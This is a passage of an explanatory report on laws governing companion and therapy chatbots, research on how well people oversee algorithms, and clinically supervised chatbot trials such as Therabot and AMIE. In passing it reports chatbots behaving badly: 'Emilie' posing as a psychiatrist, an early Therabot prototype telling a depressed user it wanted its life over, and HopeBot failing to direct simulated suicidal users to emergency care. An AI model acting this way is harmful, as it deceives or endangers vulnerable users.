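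The law replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a much longer set. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before launching a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, a child may use it for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications or remember past conversations, though the memory rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child safety audits. California dropped independent audits from SB 243 but has now adopted them for children.

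Adam's Law also involves parents in some emergencies. The Los Angeles Times reports that operators must notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* gives a broader trigger, signs of emotional distress. The difference matters because far more children are distressed than suicidal. A parent knows the child and can act at once, but usually has no clinical training, and some children are in distress because of a parent. The crisis protocol must also provide for action when a threat is "credible and imminent", but none of these accounts mentions a duty to have an employee, rather than software, make that judgement.

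| Law | Who must comply | Main trigger | Must a human act? | Reports and audits | Penalty or remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois therapy law | Anyone offering therapy; professionals who use AI | Offering therapy to the public | Yes: a licensed professional conducts therapy and approves AI-drafted plans | None required | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No | None required | Up to $15,000 per day |
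| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No | Annual report from July 2027; no audit | Injured users can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages |
| California Adam's Law | Operators of companion chatbots, chiefly those open to children | Child users; threats of self-harm | Operators notify parents in some cases | Annual risk assessments and independent audits | Civil liability |

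Some state legislatures have voted to keep minors off companion chatbots. In June 2026, New York's legislature gave final passage to a bill that would ban companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill still needed the governor's approval at that point. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill, which would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that they would not hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Hours earlier, he had signed a law requiring reminders that chatbots are not human.

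The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors nationwide. It would require users to verify their age, make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), an announcement from Hawley's office. Civil liberties groups object that the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

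The House of Representatives prefers a milder approach. In late June it passed a package of child safety measures, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that its future is unclear because it differs from the Senate's versions. For chatbots, the package requires disclosures, crisis resources and a reminder to take a break after three hours, all of which software can deliver. A Senate committee has since advanced four proposals, and Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". JCOTS found in August that Congress had passed no chatbot law. One House bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would stop states from legislating on the matters it covers.

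### Lawsuits so far

The 2026 state lawsuits that JCOTS lists come from Florida, Kentucky and Pennsylvania, none of which are among the states whose statutes this section compares. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI, a company whose users create and talk to AI characters, over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. Florida sued OpenAI for unfair and deceptive trade practices, alleging that the company led consumers to believe ChatGPT had clinical expertise. Both cases concern false claims of expertise, which officials could challenge without a new law on companion chatbots. Families have also sued. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, many involving children.

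JCOTS expects the new statutes to be hard to enforce because attorneys general have few resources and many other consumer problems to pursue. Most states also lack a technical agency that could explain what "reasonable efforts" means, audit companies or support an investigation.

### Bans and access to care

People who support reserving therapy for professionals argue that someone must be answerable for it. A therapist can lose her licence and owes her clients confidentiality, whereas companion chatbot companies don't have the same legal duty to keep conversations confidential. The case of "Emilie" also shows that a distressed user can't be expected to check a chatbot's qualifications. Supporters in Illinois also had an economic aim. Data Privacy and Security Insider quotes a statement that the law would protect the jobs of the state's "thousands of qualified behavioral health providers".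 The safety argument may still be right, but this aim is a reason to ask whether patients needed such a broad ban.

Critics reply that many people have no therapist to go to, and that a ban on AI therapy will leave them with nothing or send them to general chatbots. In surveys that JCOTS cites, 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, and 35% of psychologists have patients who treat a chatbot as an additional mental health professional. These surveys don't show whether the Illinois ban caused any of this use. To test that, researchers would need to compare how people in Illinois and similar states sought help before and after August 2025.

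The strength of the objection depends on what the ban removes. Users may lose little if it removes an untested product that claims to be a therapist. But if it removes a tested chatbot that clinicians monitor and leaves only a general chatbot that no clinician monitors, the law has made oversight worse for the people it was meant to protect. Illinois treats the untested product and the monitored one alike. A rule allowing AI conversations under close clinical supervision would distinguish between them, but the state would have to decide how much supervision is enough.

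Other critics think the companion laws require too little. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, complained to NPR that Colorado's bill contained no duty of care. Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer who represented Montoya, objected that companies need only take "technically feasible" measures to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors, and that the companies themselves will say what is feasible. A similar worry is that a company will display a hotline number and claim to have done its duty. California's SB 243 limits that risk because its duties add to those under other laws, so an operator that complied with the protocol could still face a negligence claim.

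### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day), and every three hours while it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. SB 243 required reminders every three hours for users known to be minors, and Adam's Law replaces these with its own periodic notices. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026, that such reminders may be useless or even harmful to isolated users.

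Laws that require chatbots to remind users they aren't human are based on the assumption that this makes people less attached. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an argument against this assumption. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human, and become strongly attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or tease them. Since confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, a reminder might strengthen the attachment it was supposed to weaken. A reminder might also hurt users who are comforted by a chatbot but sad that it isn't a person.

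The most serious claim is that a reminder could encourage suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality. The evidence is very thin. It includes the final message of a young person who died by suicide, and notebooks in which two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternative realities. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or other troubles caused both.

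The paper draws on earlier research rather than an experiment comparing users who received reminders with users who did not. The studies of attachment undermine the idea that users are simply mistaken about what they are talking to. But they don't rule out that a reminder could help by interrupting a long session and giving the user a chance to stop. The paper calls for more research on how to word reminders and when to pause them, and acknowledges that they may be useful in some contexts.

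New York requires the notice to state that the user is not communicating with a human, but operators have some freedom over the wording and can phrase it gently. Campos-Castillo describes the notice as including a statement that the chatbot cannot feel human emotion, but the enacted text does not require one. The law makes no exception to the timing, even for a user who is describing suicidal thoughts when the three hours are up. JCOTS recommends a permanent label on the screen, with separate reminders every two hours to take a break. A label would avoid interrupting a user in crisis to say that they are not talking to a human, though its effect on isolated users would need testing too.

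## Studies of people asked to check algorithms

Illinois relies on therapists to catch mistakes in treatment plans drafted by AI, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Rules like these protect people only if the people checking usually notice the machine's mistakes. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. Most of the results are discouraging, though hotline workers at a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania did better than would be expected from the rest of the research.

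### Watching for rare errors

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, for two hours, and press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. The double jumps were easy to see, but Mackworth reported in 1948 that volunteers missed noticeably more of them after the first half-hour.

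Reading case files is more varied than watching a dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to a benefits officer or a nurse. But they too have to spot an occasional bad case among many acceptable ones, with nothing to mark it out. More accurate software makes this harder, because the checker sees fewer mistakes to remind her to be suspicious. If the software is wrong in one case in a thousand rather than one in ten, she may work for days without seeing a mistake, and she then has good reason to expect that the next output is fine.

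Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one, especially if the reasoning behind it is hidden.

A competent checker can make a good system worse. Suppose software makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The checker reverses a share *d* of the wrong decisions, but also a share *w* of the right ones. The error rate after checking is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, which is lower than *e* only if *e* is greater than *w* / (*d* + *w*). The table uses an invented checker who catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct decisions. She improves the results only if the software is wrong more than about 7.7% of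 the time.

| Software's error rate | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Errors she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Errors after checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | about 48 | about 68 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | about 50 | about 54 |

The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a needless reversal means one extra telephone call and an uncaught error could kill someone, the checker may be worth having even at 1%. A real checker would also behave differently in each row. As she came to trust the software, she would probably reverse fewer correct decisions, but she would catch fewer errors too.

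### Green's case against oversight policies

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches.

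Discretion to overrule an algorithm is a stronger safeguard than a ban on fully automated decisions, which a clerk's routine approval can satisfy, but Green cites research in which people used that discretion badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, by contrast, judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised the number of people in jail. They were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

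The policies generally suggest that for human involvement to be "meaningful", overseers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that freedom to disagree doesn't help people who disagree in the wrong cases. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. People also continue to defer to machines after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

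Green also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can praise its algorithm as more objective than its staff and, when critics object, reply that the staff make the final decision. If something goes wrong, the staff take the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly incorrect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen the system.

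Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. Taken literally, the condition that reassured the court would therefore make the score useless.

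Green wants an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. He doesn't conclude that governments should remove the humans. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban police facial recognition, for example, however accurate it became. The agency would then consider how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well tested the algorithm is. A well-tested algorithm could largely take over decisions that follow fixed rules, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need judgement. For cases in between, the agency would have to show that people decide better with the tool than without it.

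Green proposes that developers run quick experiments with members of the public, then test the people who would use the tool, and continue monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

This would fill a gap in the AI Act, which requires no such evidence. But a small council might struggle to pay for two rounds of experiments on every tool it buys. Vendors could share results, but an overseer who performs well in one office may do worse in another with twice the caseload. Green accepts that local conditions matter, which is one reason he wants monitoring to continue after launch.

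### Professionals who received fair or unfair advice

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating in hiring and lending. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who decided whom to hire or lend to with the help of AI recommendations. These came either from a generic system that discriminated or from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then interviewed volunteers from the experiment and held workshops that included policymakers and experts on fair AI.

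The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system's advice as the fair system's, according to the European Commission, so their oversight was not enough to prevent discrimination. The Centre's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it.

An earlier summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice". People who mostly ignore both a fair and an unfair system will follow the two about equally often, as will people who approve everything. The professionals failed to separate fair advice from unfair advice in either case, but the remedy is different. Overseers who accept everything need a reason to slow down, whereas a fairer system would have a limited effect on those who ignore it, because they may bring their own prejudices to the decision.

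Discrimination is also especially hard to notice one case at a time. A rejected loan application from a woman looks like any other rejection, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent bias than against human oversight in general, since an overseer might still notice other errors, such as the software recording the wrong income.

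### What the pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared the performance of people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is usually considered a small effect.

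The average combines two opposite results. Where people outperformed the AI, they did even better with its help, but adding people made the results worse where the AI was better than they were. This is broadly what the arithmetic of reversals predicts, and it is awkward for policymakers, who tend to want a human in charge even when the software is better.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer and larger meta-analysis, found a similar result. AI agents update it as studies appear, finding papers and extracting their results with minimal human involvement, under a protocol that the researchers registered in advance. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, humans and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the difference isn't good evidence that the problem is growing. The result also depends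 on the agents having read the papers correctly.

Neither analysis shows that human oversight is useless. Requiring a person and an algorithm together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding standard, and a combination can fail it while still doing better than the person would have alone. For an agency that would otherwise have no software, the relevant comparison is with the person alone. The experiments also mostly measure how well people perform a task, whereas oversight is often meant to prevent a few terrible outcomes, which might justify a slightly lower average score.

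### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of neglect or abuse calls for an investigation. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20. The original version used county records to predict whether a child would be reported again or enter foster care. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

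For more than a year, some of the tool's scores were wrong because its database queries returned zeros for some facts about a family when the true value was not zero. After the county discovered and disclosed the fault, it became possible to calculate the scores that workers should have seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment, because researchers could not ethically give false scores on purpose to people who screen reports of child abuse.

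De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from the period of the fault, excluding those on which workers had no choice. They compared reports for which workers saw similar scores, some correct and some not. If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both kinds equally often. But among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory flag, but 57% of those that should not have had it.

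The workers did take the tool into account. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the cases that warranted a flag, up from 58%. They also seem to have been sensible about when they departed from it. When social workers visited the families in the 11 to 15 band, they offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

However, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that other facts in a case partly predicted the size of the error, so the fault did not affect families at random. Families with wrong scores may therefore have differed from others in ways a worker could hear on the telephone. A worker may have investigated such a family because she heard something alarming, without noticing that the score was wrong. This still counts as good oversight, but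 it doesn't show that people can recognise a faulty score by looking at it.

The longer paper, which adjusts for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, confirms that workers caught many cases whose scores were too low. But they seem to have been worse at dismissing false flags. Compared with similar cases that had no flag, workers appeared to investigate wrongly flagged families more often, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion. The pattern is still compatible with the earlier figures, because a false flag could lead to some investigations while having less effect than a correct one.

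### Racial disparity in the same office

The tool scored Black children as high-risk more often than white children. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether workers reduced or increased that difference. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They first reported a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for the workers using it.

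*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with better data that the county sent later.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
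| The tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding held up, but the first row changes how to interpret it. The workers prevented the tool from adding a disparity, but the disparity in their decisions was almost as large with the tool as it had been without it.

The imaginary policy would also have led to investigations of more families of both races than the workers' decisions did, which makes the comparison less direct. Fogliato and colleagues kept the overall number of investigations the same and found that following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of other reports, compared with 62% and 53% under the workers. On this measure, the workers reduced the gap from 15 percentage points to 9, a smaller but still considerable effect.

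A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because families may differ in how much they need help. Cheng and colleagues also tried to measure accuracy, and at first found the tool 4.5 points more accurate than the workers. With the corrected data, the workers were 2 points more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better. Even with correct data, the measure was doubtful, because it counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or was the subject of another report, and the decision to investigate can itself affect both.

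To learn how the workers had reduced racial disparities, the researchers watched and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021. One caseworker expected a very high score for a family with a long history of public services, and the tool gave it a 20. But the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in an investigation. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes another worker, who disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier because it "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Many of the staff thought the tool scored families who relied on public services too high, only because the county held more records on them. Black families in the county were more likely to have such records, so workers who discounted those records would have narrowed the racial gap without intending to.

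This explanation is plausible, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions, when a newer version of the tool was in use. The county also disputes part of the explanation, saying that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disproportion in investigations of low-risk children. The suggested reason is that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children. The software seems to have offset a bias in people, the reverse of what happened in Allegheny County. Such differences in information or habits between people and software may be a better argument for combining them than the idea that humans are fairer.

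### Why the hotline workers did better

The Allegheny workers had information that the tool did not. They heard the call or read a report of it, and they could look up a family's correct history in the county records even when the tool had replaced it with zeros. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary cannot check it against other sources.

Cheng and colleagues describe a routine in which caseworkers gathered information, assessed the danger and recommended a decision before running the tool. They could then compare its score with their own judgement. By contrast, professionals who are legally required to oversee an algorithm often begin with its output and have to think of reasons to doubt it.

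De-Arteaga and colleagues add that workers had time to look through the records, which matters because earlier research links time pressure to greater reliance on machines. A doctor who approves an insurer's refusals in quick succession could have the same access to each patient's file and never open it.

Workers could also disagree with the score, but they needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory flag. That extra step may explain why false flags seemed to mislead them. When an agency requires approval only for departures from the software, agreeing with it is easier. The agency could also require a second opinion on a sample of agreements, so that staff don't save effort by accepting the score.

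Workers had help from a supervisor, who read each report, and from colleagues, who discussed difficult ones with them informally. When a family was reported again, staff could sometimes see what the last investigation had found. Such feedback might teach workers when to distrust the tool, but none of the Allegheny studies could test that. They looked back at events in a single office, so they can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of time, discretion or outside information.

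Experience may also affect how closely workers' decisions follow the score. Many of the workers had screened calls for years without one. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without it. The senior staff were also far more likely to order an investigation. This doesn't prove that they were right more often, but it suggests that the results of a successful test of oversight could become outdated. As senior staff leave, an agency may lose people who are used to deciding without the tool, even though its procedures and software stay the same.

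### Training, explanations and deciding first

The evidence Green reviews suggests that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Such training often consists of warning people that the machine can be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, teaching new staff to use the original records as the experienced staff did. An agency could have new staff screen cases without the score for their first few months, but it would need to check that they kept using the records afterwards.

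In the experiments that Green cites, explanations didn't help people make better use of predictions, despite being popular with policymakers. In one case, people trusted explanations that had no connection to how the algorithm worked. The Allegheny tool gave no explanations. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the facts behind each score might have helped workers notice the zeros, or might have led them to trust the list and stop opening the records.

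Another approach is to make people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. Green considers this promising and cites experiments in which it improved the combined result of person and algorithm, but Fogliato and colleagues describe the results of such measures as mixed. This approach also takes more time because the person has to work through the whole case, and agencies often buy the software to save that time.

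Laboratory tests of these remedies may not show how people handle real cases, which is a problem for Green's proposal too. Fogliato and colleagues warn that hotline workers may treat invented calls differently from a real allegation of abuse. A worker might be more careful when a child could be in danger, or less careful after eight hours of real calls than in a one-hour experiment. An agency would need to test its overseers during ordinary shifts, for instance by planting errors in their work, as the EDPS checklist recommends, and correcting those errors before they affect a family.

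## Therabot: clinicians read every message

Staff at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire monitored every message to and from Therabot, in close to real time, during the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. Hotline workers in Allegheny County could look through a family's records before they decided anything, but a chatbot answers within seconds, so anyone checking what it tells a depressed user has to read quickly and at all hours.

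The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on Therabot in 2019. Jacobson described two early failures in a 2025 podcast interview, Maximum Fun's *Depresh Mode Ep. 209 Nicholas Jacobson*. The team first trained a model on posts from online support forums. When someone typed that they were depressed, it replied that it wanted its life to be over. The team then tried training videos for therapists, which produced a model that mostly answered "mm-hm" and soon traced the user's problems to their mother. More than 100 people then wrote new training conversations, which experts checked. About six months before ChatGPT appeared, the team judged nine in ten replies to be personal and based on evidence, up from one in ten. The remaining one in ten was still a high failure rate for a product meant for people who are ill.

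### Who took part and what changed

For *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) used Meta ads to recruit 210 adults across the United States who had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that people in the last group had not developed an eating disorder, so their results are more relevant to prevention than to treatment.

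The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted the first group daily to talk. They could then use it for another four weeks without prompts. Jacobson said in The Dartmouth's *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that people on the waiting list could seek other treatment in the meantime.

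Therabot users improved significantly more than the waiting group in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores, so they don't measure how much of the change the chatbot caused. A waiting list is also easy to outperform because it offers no treatment. Heinz and his co-authors want future trials to compare Therabot with another active treatment, including in-person therapy of similar length.

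It is less clear how ill the participants were. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis. But Jacobson told Maximum Fun that the average participant with depression was moderately to severely depressed, which is hard to reconcile with excluding people with severe depression. Either way, we can learn little from the results about people with psychosis or mania, or about those who are already suicidal when they start using a chatbot.

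### How the supervision worked

Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes what happened when a Therabot user seemed to be in danger. Suppose the bereaved woman from the opening section had typed her message into Therabot. A classifier, software that sorts messages into categories, would have checked it for signs of a crisis. If it found any, a button would have flashed on her screen, offering a direct connection to the emergency services, the 988 suicide helpline or a text-based crisis service. At the same time, a member of staff would have called or texted her to assess the danger and arrange more care if needed.

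Therabot would have kept talking to her even if she ignored the button and refused to answer the phone. Many general chatbots used to end the conversation at this point and show a fixed message. Jacobson thought ending the conversation could do serious harm, because it would take away something the user was still willing to engage with. The classifier also raised false alarms, for example when people talked about death without intending to act on their thoughts.

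In a separate check, clinicians and researchers read the chatbot's replies after users had received them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the user to correct it. Users could also report errors. In Baum and Laux's terms, the staff were a switch, since every reply took effect without their approval. A user who immediately followed bad medical advice could be harmed before the correction arrived.

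Jacobson said he read nearly every message himself during the first half of the trial and didn't get much sleep. Dartmouth reports that participants used Therabot more at times associated with feeling unwell, such as the middle of the night.

### What the interventions show

Heinz and colleagues report that staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. About 100 people used the chatbot and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000, far below the one in ten that the team had earlier found unsatisfactory. The chatbot may have improved, or staff may have contacted users only about replies that could hurt them. Staff may also have missed some inappropriate replies, since tired readers easily overlook errors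 this rare.

The 15 safety contacts occurred even though the researchers had tried to exclude people at high risk. Screening at the start can't reveal what will happen to someone over the next eight weeks, and a company that relied on it alone would have had no one ready to respond.

Everyone in the trial used Therabot under supervision. This probably explains little of the average improvement in symptoms, because at least 70 of the roughly 100 users never needed an intervention. Supervision matters more for the safety results, which come from a chatbot combined with a team that was ready to telephone people. The trial doesn't show whether any of those 28 cases would have ended badly without the team. A company that released the same software without staff could cite the trial as evidence that it relieves depression, but not that it is safe. Jacobson told The Dartmouth that the results don't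 apply to other companies' products at all.

### A doctor watching each conversation

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) used even closer supervision. It tested AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. One of seven physicians watched each chat live on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight.

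The researchers trained these physicians to interrupt a chat under any of four conditions:

- The patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The conversation was causing the patient significant distress.
- The physician saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

No physician had to stop a chat. After each chat, the physician spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. A different clinician, who had received the transcript, then saw the patient at the appointment.

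AMIE may still have made minor errors, since a physician could wait to address those until the conversation afterwards. The true share of chats that would need stopping could also be as high as about 3%, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats. The patients were also relatively safe, since clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them.

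Written stopping rules have an advantage over a general instruction to look out for trouble, because the supervisor knows when to act and an auditor can check whether they did. The conversation afterwards also helps, because every patient hears about errors within minutes. But a physician who watches a whole chat could have spent that time talking to the patient, so this arrangement makes sense for testing a system but not for relieving a shortage of doctors.

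At Alan, a French health insurer, a physician rates each reply from the medical chatbot, Mo, within 15 minutes. This delay lets a doctor cover several conversations at once, which lowers the cost of review. The wait doesn't harm most patients with a rash or a sore throat, but it could be dangerous for someone who has just described a plan to kill themselves. Rating a reply also protects the patient only if the doctor contacts them when the reply is bad.

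### Oversight in other chatbot trials

Most researchers who test mental health chatbots oversee them much less closely. Olisaeloka and colleagues found 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health, from 11 countries and published between 2023 and 2025. They describe some human oversight during use in seven of those studies.

| Chatbot | What people did during use |
| --- | --- |
| Therabot | Staff supervised all replies and corrected inappropriate ones |
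| VCounselor | Trained counsellors supervised replies in real time |
| ExpandXR | Therapists watched exposure exercises and could adjust or end them |
| Limbic Care | Clinicians supervised its use alongside group therapy in Britain's health service |
| Clare and Emohaa | Moderators monitored conversations and reviewed flagged content |
| ComPeer | Researchers stayed in contact with participants |

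Most of the other studies reported no human monitoring. Developers had put more work into the software, for example by training models on therapy conversations or writing instructions that limited what the models could discuss. These measures sometimes failed. When researchers sent simulated suicidal messages to the chatbot HopeBot, it offered general reassurance and did not direct the user to emergency care.

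Only two of the 21 studies, those of Therabot and a generative version of the chatbot Woebot, had a formal process for monitoring adverse events, meaning harm or other unwanted incidents. The Woebot researchers recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. None of the 21 defined what counted as an adverse event for a chatbot.

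The lack of a definition has caused confusion about Therabot. Olisaeloka and colleagues count its inappropriate medical advice as an adverse event, but *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a report on a later chatbot trial, cites Heinz and colleagues as having found none. A reader of the second paper could easily conclude that Therabot's staff never needed to intervene. Studies that don't monitor conversations are even harder to interpret, since they may report no harm only because nobody looked for it.

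The review covers published research, so it doesn't show how most commercial chatbots operate. Companies may have safeguards they have never described in a journal, or fewer safeguards than the researchers had.

### Whether supervision can end

A large service would struggle to supervise users as closely as the Therabot team did. Users spent an average of just over six hours with the chatbot. Even if reviewers could read four times as fast as people chat, checking the messages of 100,000 such users would take about 480 full-time reviewers eight weeks. Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that checking every interaction is unlikely to scale and suggest using software to select conversations for people to review.

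Jacobson also wants to reduce supervision as evidence of safety accumulates. He told Maximum Fun that reading every message was right for a first trial, but that in later trials staff could read only those flagged by risk-detection software. The shortage of clinicians is a strong reason to want this. Jacobson estimates that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. If clinicians had to read every message, chatbots could help few of the people who can't find a clinician.

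Medicine already allows some treatments of this kind to run without supervision. Kabrel, Stade and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care*, point to prescription digital therapeutics, programs that a clinician prescribes much like a drug. Two American examples are Rejoyn, for symptoms of depression, and reSET-O, for opioid use disorder. A clinician decides that the program suits the patient, who then uses it largely unmonitored. On this view, patients shouldn't need monitoring once a trial has shown that a treatment is safe.

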